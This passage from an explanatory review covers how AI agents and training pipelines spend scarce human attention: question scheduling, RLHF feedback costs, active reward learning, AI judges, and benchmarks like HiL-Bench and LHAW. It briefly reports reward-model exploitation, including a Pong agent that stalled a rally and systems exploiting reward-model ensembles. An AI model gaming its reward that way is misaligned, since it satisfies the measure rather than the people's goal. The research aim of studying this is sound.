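| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The prices made the most difference when the person's time was scarce and searching had a high cost. In that setting, a search succeeded with probability 0.24. For a single agent with no other work, success would save 0.5 of the person's time and 4 in waiting, so a search was worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, less than its cost of 1.5. If another agent is also stuck waiting for the person, a successful search saves that agent four periods too, which raises the value of the search to 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04. The pairwise policy made 3.6 searches per set here, and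 the version without prices made none.

The average saving in that setting was 11.2%, with a standard deviation of 27.2% across ten sets. That gives a standard error of almost 9 points, so the result alone is weak evidence of any saving, though it agrees with the 9.4% that the model predicts.

### The assumptions

In the case study, the agents recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the answer. Real records are messier, and the model assumes that every search result and every human answer is correct. An outdated record would do more harm than a failed search, because the agent would withdraw the question that could have exposed the error.

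The model's agents also lack Friday's adjustable autonomy, so they never act on a guess when nobody replies. Letting them guess where mistakes are easy to undo would shorten the queue, though the person would have to give some attention to checking the guesses.

The model assumes that the controller knows p, α and a. To test the effect of errors, Wang and colleagues gave the policy wrong values in 144 of the four-task cases, for example by halving p or moving a up or down by 0.2. Its average excess cost rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, and the worst single case reached 10.3%. When the policy underestimated the person's availability by 0.2, the version without prices did slightly better, with an average excess of 0.53%. These errors are fairly mild and concern only the probabilities. A real controller would also have to estimate how urgent each task is, which users may never have told it.

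The model's treatment of the person is probably its least realistic part. The person is equally likely to be available in every period, whatever happened in the one before, and a notification carries the same penalty whether the person is deep in thought or between tasks. Wang and colleagues note that people often check in for a while and answer several questions in a row. The model gives five questions saved for one break the same total penalty as five spread over an afternoon, but the saved questions should be far less disruptive if much of the harm of an interruption lies in getting back to one's own work.

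A single controller also needs access to every task, and the set of tasks is fixed at the start. Someone who uses agents from two companies has two queues, and neither company's software has information about how urgent the other's questions are. New tasks arrive during the day, as do emails and questions from colleagues. The controller would treat an hour spent helping a colleague simply as an hour when the person was unavailable.

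## Spending human judgments in training from feedback

The scheduling model for several agents divides one person's limited answers among the tasks that need them. A developer who trains a model from human feedback also has a limited supply of answers, but often buys them from people hired to judge outputs for tasks they didn't set, so different costs matter.

### Paid raters and interrupted users

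A request for a comparison doesn't interrupt a hired rater, because making comparisons is the job. The relevant factors are wages, time and fatigue. A user asked for a rating in the middle of other work is interrupted, as BusyBody's participants were, so the expected cost of interruption applies.

Interrupting a user can cost far more than paying someone for a judgment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's comparisons of short video clips. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, or about 0.7 cents each. Kapoor and Horvitz assumed that a probe cost a user one dollar even when the user was not busy. At those figures, one interruption costs as much as about 140 paid comparisons.

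The relative cost gap between users and hired raters narrows when judgments take longer. At $20 an hour, a five-minute comparison costs $1.67 in time whoever makes it, and interrupting a user, if valued at $1, adds 60% to that. A product is therefore a poor place to collect quick comparisons that a hired rater could make just as well. It is better suited to judgments that only the user can make, such as whether a reply met the need behind the request.

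A person's situation also determines whether a system should focus on saving their time or their attention. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) contrasts a driver who helps a self-driving car improve with an expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot. The driver is in the car anyway, so the length of the teaching hardly matters, but each demand to check the road is a burden. The expert has set the time aside, so keeping the session short matters more than reducing how much of it needs close attention.

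### Counting the hours

An attention budget is the number of judgments multiplied by the time each one takes. If a developer collects 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each, the raters work for about 8,300 hours, or roughly four working years for one person.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues needed far less human feedback, collecting 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Contractors compared clips lasting one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers themselves taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

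Christiano and colleagues also looked at how clip length affects the rater's time. With very short clips, raters spent a while working out what was happening, so shortening the clip further saved little time. With longer clips, the time rose roughly in proportion to the length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in the proportional range.

Text takes longer to compare. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on getting more out of each comparison, includes an example about a 1933 order on gold. A rater would have to read a short article, a question about it and two answers, about 430 words in all. At 240 words a minute, the reading alone would take nearly two minutes, about 27 times as long as a clip took. The article and question make up about 190 of those words, so a rater who read them once and judged four pairs of answers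 would save about a third of the reading time. However, four comparisons on one article would probably teach a model less than four on different articles.

In *Hybrid preferences*, a blog post for the research institute Ai2, Miranda (2024) says researchers typically collect thousands of such judgments. Asghari and colleagues trained a model on real human judgments to stand in for raters in their experiments, but their description of it doesn't include how many judgments they used or how long the judgments took. Readers would need both figures to work out how much human attention the method used.

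### Paying to see a reward

Some of the early work on rationing feedback concerned robots. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. For many tasks nobody can write a good formula for the reward, so a person has to supply it. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, had an expert rate the grasps of a robot hand that was learning to pick up a box without seeing it. After each round of 15 grasps, the program decided whether to ask:

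1. It picked the most promising grasp so far, judging by the estimated reward and the uncertainty about it.
2. If the expert had already rated that grasp, it asked nothing more until the next round.
3. Otherwise it divided its uncertainty about the grasp by the noise in the expert's ratings, and asked only if the result was above a threshold λ.
4. After each new rating it updated its estimates and went back to the first step.

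In the simulations, the noise in the ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, so with λ at 1.5 the program asked only when it was unsure of the reward by more than 30 points. Raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 cut the questions by about half and moderately hurt performance. At 2, performance clearly fell. On the real robot, however, Daniel and colleagues set λ to 3 and the robot still learned, so a threshold tuned on one task may be wrong for another.

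The robot made 150 grasps in each of three trials and requested 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The third trial needed more because a thumb joint failed after about 80 grasps. The robot had to find a new grip, which produced finger forces unlike any the expert had rated. A system that asks when it is uncertain can start asking again on its own after such a change, but only if the change affects what it measures. In one further trial, the robot learned to grasp a wooden pestle using only the ratings collected for the box.

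Daniel and colleagues preferred ratings to comparisons because choosing between two options gives at most one bit of information, whereas experiments on human judgment suggest people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits about a single quality. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. In their tests, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores on simulated robots, but neither was consistently better on Atari games. The scores were the exact rewards of the task, so these tests don't show how comparisons would perform against noisy human ratings.

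#### Who should start the exchange

Amir and colleagues studied who should decide when teaching happens. A student program learned to play Pac-Man, and a teacher program that already played well could tell it which move to make, up to a fixed number of times. The experiments measure how much a teacher would have to watch, but because the teacher was a program, they can't show how well a tired or distracted person would teach.

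The student learned fastest when the teacher watched constantly and corrected wrong moves in important situations. After 200 games of training it scored 3,056 points on average, compared with 2,688 for the next best method. But the teacher had to look at about 72,400 game states. If the student alone decided when to ask, the teacher looked at 6,400 states at most, but the student learned more slowly.

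As a compromise, the student called the teacher when a situation seemed important, meaning that its best and worst moves differed widely in expected score. The teacher then decided whether to step in. The student learned as well as it did under constant watching, and the teacher looked at 11% fewer states, but the teaching lasted 140 games instead of 90. (One sentence in the paper has 50 instead of 90, but 50 seems to be the difference between the two.) A driver would prefer the compromise, while a visiting expert might well prefer to watch constantly and finish sooner. When the student had practised for 300 games beforehand instead of 100, it judged importance better. The compromise then spared the teacher about 92,000 states, compared with 7,700 before, and took only ten games longer than constant watching.

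Uncertainty was a poor reason to call the teacher. A student that called when its moves looked about equally good learned more slowly than one that called at random half the time, and it needed more of the teacher's attention. Moves can look equally good because the choice doesn't matter. Amir and colleagues expect uncertainty to be a better guide in tasks where no single mistake is disastrous, such as mapping new territory.

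#### A price on every reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) made the cost of feedback part of the learning problem. The agent earns a reward for every action but sees it only if it incurs a fixed cost, c. It should do so when the value of the information exceeds c.

In the simplest version, an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Krueger and colleagues argue that it should ask for a while and then stop for good. If it skips one question, it faces the next round with the same information and fewer rounds left, so an answer is worth less than before. The argument depends on the rewards staying the same, and the robot with the broken thumb shows what happens when they change.

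Looking only one question ahead would again make the agent stop too early, so Krueger and colleagues estimate how many questions in a row it would take for the second-best option to overtake the best, and call this number m. The agent keeps asking as long as

c × m < α × the expected loss from settling on the best-looking option now

where α is a setting that makes the agent more or less eager to ask. Suppose c is 2, m is 10 and α is 1. Changing the agent's mind would then cost about 20. If settling now would lose an expected 50 over the remaining rounds, the agent should go on asking. If only a few rounds are left and the expected loss is 15, it should stop.

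In tasks with several steps, some rewards are never worth asking a human about. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a player gains nothing by learning how good that position is. Krueger and colleagues tested this idea in a corridor that forks at the end, where the agent should ask only about the two final states. Methods that estimated the value of information for each state did better there because they did not ask about states the agent had to pass through. In a second environment, a simple chain with a reward at the end, the same methods asked too many questions and did worse than a method that asked equally often about every state. When the penalty for asking was high, an agent that never asked did remarkably well in the chain. The researchers caution that these experiments are not a rigorous evaluation.

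Schulze and Evans (2018) study the same problem in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. Their Early Fork environment is the opposite of the corridor. All its rewards matter for a choice at the start, so the agent should ask about every one.

Krueger and colleagues assume that the reward arrives as soon as the agent requests it. They point out that having to be ready to answer at any moment burdens a person even if no question comes, and suggest that the query cost could vary with the situation. A varying cost would incorporate the estimates of interruption cost from BusyBody and related systems, which a constant c leaves out.

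### Asking where reward models disagree

Christiano and colleagues needed far fewer judgments than one per action because they trained a reward model. If the model gives two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If two options score 2 and 1, the model predicts a 0.73 probability that a rater will prefer the first. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the comparisons collected so far. The researchers also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so that one mistake wouldn't distort the model. The agent was then trained on the model's scores, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what it did.

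To choose the comparisons, the researchers trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they meant to show, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models put the probability that a person prefers the first clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is 0.107, and the answer will show that at least one of them is badly wrong. If all three predict 0.5, the average is the same but the variance is zero, and a single answer would change the models little.

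Christiano and colleagues then tested this rule against picking pairs at random, using simulated raters who always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. They averaged five runs on each robot task and three on each game. In some tasks, the agent performed worse when pairs were chosen by disagreement than when they were chosen at random. They called their rule a crude approximation and wrote that ideally they would choose pairs by the expected value of information, which they left to later work.

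The timing of the questions made a clearer difference. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model was trained only on a beginner's behaviour. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. They therefore asked questions throughout training, at a rate that roughly halved each time the length of training doubled. This schedule agrees with the value-of-probing formula and keeps some questions for behaviour that appears late.

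In 2017, the researchers also thought that reducing the number of labels further would save little money. One Atari agent cost about 25 dollars in computing and 36 dollars in labels, so halving the labels would have cut the total by only 30%. Labels for text cost much more, because 5,000 comparisons at two minutes each take 167 hours, or about 1,200 dollars at the same wage.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

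Disagreement among reward models is informative only if their predictions differ where they lack the data to predict well. Reward models for text usually start from the same pre-trained language model, which makes such differences less likely. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports that, for a group of reward models whose final layers were initialized differently, choosing comparisons for people to judge by the models' disagreement did no better than choosing at random. The group's average predictions were well calibrated, but its disagreement was only weakly related to its errors, probably because the models were so similar. The paper suggests training several language models from scratch to get more variety.

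*Helping or Herding?* (2023) studied groups of reward models that came from separate pre-training runs. The groups did better than single reward models, but systems trained on them could still exploit their weaknesses because all the models made similar mistakes. The study used the groups to score outputs, but shared mistakes also matter when choosing which cases to ask a person about. If every model makes the same mistake, they all agree, and a rule based on disagreement won't send that case to a person.

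Later results are better. According to Asghari and colleagues, Dwaracherla and colleagues found in 2024 that choosing comparisons by uncertainty could significantly improve reward models, though the language model that produced the responses stayed fixed. Asghari and colleagues say methods in the earlier literature cut the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts than their own.

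#### A tenfold saving with simulated raters

Asghari and colleagues trained Gemma, Google's nine-billion-parameter language model, on up to 200,000 different prompts about topics like writing, coding and science. The model wrote responses to each prompt, and a simulated rater chose between two of them. The researchers compared four methods.

| Method | Model that writes the responses | How it chooses the pair |
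|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model throughout | At random |
| Periodic | A model retrained from scratch every 25,600 comparisons | At random |
| Online | The current model, updated after every 64 comparisons | At random from 16 responses |
| Information-directed | The current model, updated after every 64 comparisons | The pair, out of 16 responses, with the most disagreement |

The disagreement comes from 100 small networks attached to one large reward model. Each is paired with a fixed random network, which keeps their predictions different until the data bring them into agreement. This adds well under 5% to the parameter count and partly remedies the sameness found in 2022. All 100 still rely on the same underlying model, so they may share its blind spots. The researchers list modelling uncertainty deeper in the reward model as future work.

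One of their prompts, which asked whether a remark about getting water from lettuce and cucumbers was positive or negative, shows which pairs the rule selects. Of 16 responses, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and choosing between them gives no information about the remark. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the information-directed method matched the offline method with 200,000. At two minutes per comparison, that would reduce rating time from about 6,700 hours to 670. However, the offline method was the weakest of the three alternatives, and the tenfold reduction combines the effects of choosing pairs, updating the model continuously, and slightly adjusting the training signal, which stopped performance from collapsing partway through. A developer who already trains online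 would gain less from the selection rule alone, and the paper doesn't give a single figure for that gain.

A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the raters. It drew each choice at random, with probabilities set by its scores, so its noise was simple and regular and included no errors from fatigue or misread questions. The same simulated rater also judged the final comparison against the original model, so any bias in the rater would have carried over to the trained model and raised its score. Results with people could differ. On most of the Atari games Christiano and colleagues tested, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer simulated ones.

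The most striking claim is a projection. Asghari and colleagues expect a million comparisons with their method to match a billion with the offline one, a thousandfold saving. They fitted each method's win rate against the original model with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted separately for each method. The curve assumes that every method would eventually win every time, and that the two methods keep the same rates of improvement forever. Going from a tenfold saving at 20,000 comparisons to a thousandfold one at a million requires b to be roughly twice as large for the new method. A billion comparisons is 5,000 times as many as the number of training prompts. The tenfold saving is a measurement, and the thousandfold one depends on a curve far outside the data.

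#### Theory and other selection rules

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* is one of many attempts to make exploration more efficient. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes early online methods as exploring passively, getting some variety from the language model's randomness but without steering towards informative pairs. Newer methods give a bonus to unfamiliar responses or choose which prompts to use.

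*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) studies worst-case guarantees. Earlier methods favoured responses that might turn out to be good, and the bounds on their losses during learning grow exponentially with some of the model's parameters. The new scheme has a bound that grows only polynomially. This kind of guarantee rules out very bad cases, but it doesn't show how many labels a developer should plan for.

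Some methods called active selection save no human time. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), one of them picks an informative subset of comparisons that people have already labelled, to reduce the computing needed for training.

### Sharing the work with AI judges

A developer can also have a language model make some of the comparisons. AI judges are cheaper and more consistent than people, but they have biases and make errors. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a router called HyPER that sends each comparison either to people or to a language model.

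Learning to defer needs a correct answer to each case to tell whether the human or the model is more likely to be right. Preferences often have no correct answer, so Miranda and colleagues judged a mixture of labels by the reward model it produced. They used 10,000 comparisons labeled by both people and language models, and trained a second model to predict how well a reward model trained on a given mixture would perform. They then chose the mixture with the best predicted performance. The resulting reward models did better than those trained only on human labels or only on AI labels. They also simulated the method on three other datasets, and it worked on all of them.

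The comparisons that gained from a human label included those whose prompts raised a moderate safety concern or had moderately complex intent. Two guesses may explain this. People and AI judges may mostly agree on requests that are plainly harmless or plainly dangerous, so a human label makes little difference there. For very complex requests, a rater may do no better than the AI judge.

Building the router also takes human labels. If each of the 10,000 comparisons in its training set took five minutes, labelling them took over 800 hours. If the router then halves the number of human labels needed, it takes 20,000 new comparisons to save as many labels as went into building it, or fewer if those labels also help train the reward model. For a small project, labelling everything by hand could take less work.

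Some routing systems don't involve people at all. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) note that ordinary reward models do badly on inputs unlike their training data, while strong language models that reason before judging do much better but take far more computing. Their system therefore consults the strong judge when the reward model is uncertain. A developer could add a person as a third level, for cases where the strong judge is also uncertain. But a case that both models got confidently wrong would never reach the person, which is the same difficulty as in *Helping or Herding?*.

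AI could also change how long each human judgment takes. Asghari and colleagues suggest that instead of comparing two responses from scratch, a person might check an AI-written reason for preferring one of them. This could be quicker for long or technical answers, but it could also make raters less careful, as the clarifying questions seem to have done in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

### Uncertain comparisons and valuable ones

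Most of these methods select comparisons whose outcome the model can't predict. The results from Pac-Man, the corridor and the 2017 test against random choice show that such comparisons aren't always worth making.

Choosing comparisons by uncertainty alone can waste human judgments, partly because it ignores how often each kind of request occurs. Suppose one in 20 requests to a model is for an email and one in 10,000 is for a poem in an obscure form. The probability that its reward model scores the worse of two styles higher is 0.1 for emails and 0.5, no better than chance, for poems. If one human comparison is enough to correct the reward model in either case, the email comparison prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 mistakes per request, and the poem comparison prevents 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005. The email comparison prevents 100 times as many mistakes, but a rule based on uncertainty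 would choose the poem comparison.

A comparison can also be uncertain because it concerns two responses that the finished model would never give. Knowing which of two bad answers is worse is little help to a model that has learned to give good ones. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* therefore chooses comparisons by a criterion tied directly to the final model's performance. In robotics, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) had taken a similar approach in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*. Their new rule, expected policy divergence, is based on how much a rating would change the robot's behaviour, as its name indicates.

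Raters may also disagree with one another. A speaker at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML argued that this often happens because their viewpoints differ, and that it is wrong to treat it as error. If 60% of people prefer one response, a single rater will give the minority view 40% of the time. Taking the majority of three raters raises the chance of getting the more popular answer to only 65%, for three times the labour. Where 95% of people agree, one rater is nearly always enough. A developer who wants one reward model for everybody should therefore avoid many of the contested pairs, but one who wants to model the differences between people needs them, with several raters on each.

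### What selection itself costs

In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, the information-directed method wrote 16 responses per comparison, against two for the offline method, but it needed only a tenth of the comparisons. It therefore wrote fewer responses for its questions, about 320,000 compared with 400,000. Tuning may cost more than generating these responses. The researchers developed all four methods by trial and error, which takes no human judgments when the rater is a program. With hired raters, ten attempts at 20,000 comparisons each would use 200,000, as many as the offline method needed. A developer could tune with a simulated rater first, at the risk of choosing settings that don't suit people.

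The online methods also make the raters and the model wait for each other. They update the model after every 64 comparisons, and the next questions depend on the answers. If a comparison takes two minutes, eight raters need 16 minutes for each batch and 83 hours for 20,000 comparisons. They have to be available whenever the model is ready, and they sit idle while it updates. Raters for the offline method could work in any order and at any hour. Christiano and colleagues avoided the wait by letting the agent keep practising while people answered. But the contractors worked at an uneven pace, and the researchers suspected that this concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the training.

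Counting labels instead of minutes can also exaggerate the saving. In the example about the gold order, the pair of answers with the least disagreement totaled about 60 words, and the pair with the most totaled about 240. Including time to read the article, a rater would need a little over one minute for the uninformative pair and nearly two for the informative one. If the selected pairs generally take 50% longer than random ones, a tenfold saving in labels is less than a sevenfold saving in time. A rater who sees only difficult pairs may also tire sooner and make more mistakes.

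The selected comparisons also over-represent whatever the reward model was uncertain about at one stage of its training, so its accuracy on them is a poor measure of its accuracy on ordinary requests. If the developer replaces the language model next year, the 20,000 comparisons will have been chosen to fill gaps in the old model, and the new one may have different gaps. A random set of the same size would have taught the old model less but might be more useful for training the new one.

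## Checking whether a system asks well

The log of a system's questions is a biased sample because it includes only the cases where the system chose to ask. It can show how many questions were needless, but not how many the system should have asked and didn't. A fair test of an asking policy needs tasks chosen at random, like the validation probes in the 2008 BusyBody field study.

### Counting needless and missed questions

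A developer can judge a policy in six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of tasks, including those in which the system asked nothing.
2. Find out what the right result was for each task, from the user or from complete instructions.
3. Count the needless questions, whose answers changed nothing, and separately the missed ones, where the system made a mistake that an answer would have prevented.
4. Multiply the number of questions by the cost of an interruption and the number of missed ones by the cost of a mistake, and add the two. Useful questions count as interruptions too.
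5. Do the same for never asking, always asking and asking below a fixed level of confidence, with the level chosen on other tasks.
6. Repeat the sums with lower and higher costs per question.

Suppose the system needs an answer in 20 of 100 sampled tasks, and each mistake costs $6. The counts in the table are invented, and the last four columns give the total cost in dollars at four different costs per question.

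| Policy | Questions | Needless | Missed | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1 | $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 20 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Always ask | 100 | 80 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| Fixed threshold | 40 | 25 | 5 | 34 | 50 | 70 | 230 |
| Eager policy | 50 | 32 | 2 | 17 | 37 | 62 | 262 |
| Sparing policy | 20 | 6 | 6 | 38 | 46 | 56 | 136 |

At 50 cents a question, the eager policy costs $37 in total and the sparing policy costs $46. At one dollar a question, the sparing policy is cheaper, at $56 compared with $62. They break even at 80 cents, where the eager policy's 30 extra questions cost as much as the four mistakes they prevent. Always asking is best at 10 cents a question and never asking is best at $5, so a developer who reports results for only one question cost can determine which policy looks best by choosing that cost.

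The result also depends on very few mistakes. If the eager policy had prevented three, rather than four, more mistakes than the sparing one, the break-even cost would be 60 cents.

### HiL-Bench

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents on both kinds of error. It uses 150 coding tasks and 150 database queries from existing benchmarks. Annotators added three to five problems, called "blockers", to each, for a total of 1,131. About 42% of the blockers are missing facts, such as a query about "quick pit stops" with no time limit. About 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

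Each blocker had to be realistic and have a single correct resolution that an agent could neither guess nor look up. The annotators couldn't remove a common default such as three retries, because an agent could guess it. The researchers kept a task only if models almost always failed it without asking and at least one model usually solved it when given all the answers.

Most blockers become apparent only as the agent works. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of blockers when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. An assistant that asks all its questions at the start would therefore do badly on these tasks.

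The agent asks through a tool that passes its question to a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers the agent resolves. The main score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

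An agent that resolves 80% of the blockers with 8% precision scores only 14.5%. The table gives this score for both kinds of task combined, and the share of tasks an agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
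| GLM-5.1 | 21% | 23% | 42% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 62% | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
| Grok 4.20 | 8% | 19% | 28% | 23% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 7% | 41% | 12% | 19% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

With all the answers supplied at the start, the four models in the main experiment solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the coding tasks. When they had to ask, they solved 5–39% of the database tasks and 1–9% of the coding tasks. Some of this drop comes from the scoring, which counts a task as solved only if the agent resolves every blocker in it. An agent that found each of four blockers half the time, independently, would find all four in one attempt out of 16, and in at least one of three attempts about 18% of the time.

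Small differences between models' scores mean little. Four models, the two Claude models, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, share first place on a version of the leaderboard for Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that does not include GPT-5.5, because their margins of error are about five points.

Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, however much a question costs. In the invented example, the eager policy scores 51% and the sparing one 70%, yet the eager policy is better whenever a question costs less than 80 cents. Precision and recall are more useful separately, because a developer can combine them with the costs in their own setting.

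Every task in HiL-Bench also needs at least three questions. The benchmark can penalise an agent for asking badly, but it includes no complete requests, where the agent should ask nothing. This matters for anyone choosing an assistant for everyday work, where many requests are presumably clear enough to carry out without questions.

Trinh and colleagues also used the benchmark to train a smaller model, Qwen3 32B. It earned 0.3 for each question that uncovered a blocker, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and earned up to 1 at the end for the share of blockers found. It got better at asking on held-out tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with coding tasks and vice versa.

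With these rewards, a hit in a task with four blockers adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking raises the expected reward when the chance of a hit is above 0.1 / 0.65, or about 15%. At that threshold, the model would ask between five and six irrelevant questions for each useful one. A developer training an assistant for busy people should probably use a larger penalty.

### LHAW

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, include tasks where a question is needless. They built 285 underspecified variants of tasks from three benchmarks, and Gulati and colleagues later drew their timing experiment from this collection. A language model listed the facts in each task's instructions and rated how much each mattered and how easily an agent could guess it. It then deleted one or two. The researchers ran agents on the results and sorted the variants by what happened:

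- In 121 outcome-critical variants, every attempt failed.
- In 94 divergent variants, some attempts succeeded and the outcomes varied.
- In 70 benign variants, the agents succeeded every time despite the gap.

Pu and colleagues discarded variants that had become valid new tasks. For example, deleting the age range from a request for users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request for all users.

The labels are not entirely firm, because whether a gap matters depends partly on the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical coding variants without any help, and a later model may be able to fill gaps that the models used for sorting could not.

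The researchers gave each agent a tool for asking a simulated user and compared its results with and without the tool. The table shows the 100 variants that involve using software tools. Gain per question is the rise in percentage points divided by the total number of questions.

| Model | Solved without asking | Solved with asking | Runs with a question | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
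| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 used more than twice as many questions. Asking often helped GPT-5.2 on the coding variants, where it asked in 81% of runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and stayed at 79%.

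Gain per question is a poor target, because an agent can raise it by asking one obvious question and no others. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model, 0.24, but it asked in only 18% of runs and gained less than five points. An agent should be judged by whether its next question is worth interrupting the user for.

Another experiment allows a rough estimate of this. Pu and colleagues varied how the user was described to Sonnet 4.5 and ran the model 300 times under each condition. When the user was described as a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions, and asking raised its average score for partial progress by 16.7 points. With no description, it asked 186 questions and the gain was 23.3 points. When the user was described as a supervisor waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions and the gain was 25.6 points.

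If a completed task is worth 10 dollars, the executive's 124 questions were worth about 4 dollars each, the next 62 about 3.20 dollars each, and the last 80 about 90 cents each. If an interruption costs 1.80 dollars, as it did for the person who was probably busy, the middle setting is best. The average gain per question doesn't show this, since it is 0.13 for both the executive and the setting with no description. The 2.3-point gain from the last 80 questions is small enough to be chance. The researchers left the cost of a user's time to future work.

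### Simulated users

In both benchmarks the simulated user replies at once, never tires and always knows the right answer. Each of these assumptions makes asking look better than it would be with real people, who may not have decided on a date range when asked for one and may answer carelessly by the fifth question of an afternoon. Neither benchmark tests what an agent does when nobody replies, which was the hardest part of the problem for Friday.

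A developer can account for some of this. In the invented example, if a quarter of the useful questions got no usable answer, the break-even cost would again fall to 60 cents.

Simulated users can also make asking look worse. In HiL-Bench, one question gets at most one answer, whereas a person asked about a date range may also mention the file format. A sensible question counts as irrelevant if it's about something the annotators hadn't listed.

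Some studies have checked simulated people against real ones, but mostly on single judgments. Trinh and colleagues had two annotators label agents' questions as relevant or irrelevant, with a third to settle disagreements. Measured against those labels, their tool had 97% precision and 91% recall, so it rejected about one valid question in eleven. They consider rejecting a valid question more damaging than accepting a bad one, yet the tool did it more often. In the test of REVOIR, people agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 final answers. In the 2017 Atari experiments, agents trained on human comparisons did about as well as those trained on simulated ones, or slightly worse. None of these results shows how many questions a person will answer before giving up on an assistant.

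### A design checklist

A team can find some faults before collecting any data by inspecting the interface. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) provides 18 guidelines for this purpose. The researchers gathered 168 recommendations from industry, the press and research papers, grouped them into 35 concepts and cut these to 20 guidelines. Eleven members of their team then tried the guidelines on 13 products and reduced them to 18.

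Next, 49 design practitioners examined 20 popular products, such as email programs and voice assistants, and reported 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. The researchers reworded nine guidelines that had caused confusion, and 11 experts preferred the new wording for all but one.

This shows that designers can understand the guidelines and recognise them in products, but not that products following them work better. The researchers also recruited the practitioners through mailing lists at one large software company.

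For a system that asks questions, seven of the guidelines turn into useful checks:

- Does the question come at a suitable point in the user's task?
- Can the user ignore it easily?
- Can the user correct the result afterwards?
- Does the system ask, or do less, when it is unsure of the goal?
- Does it explain why it acted as it did?
- Does it keep recent answers, so that the user needn't repeat them?
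- Can the user control how often it asks?

Practitioners found that products often failed to explain themselves or to offer general controls, so those two checks deserve particular attention.

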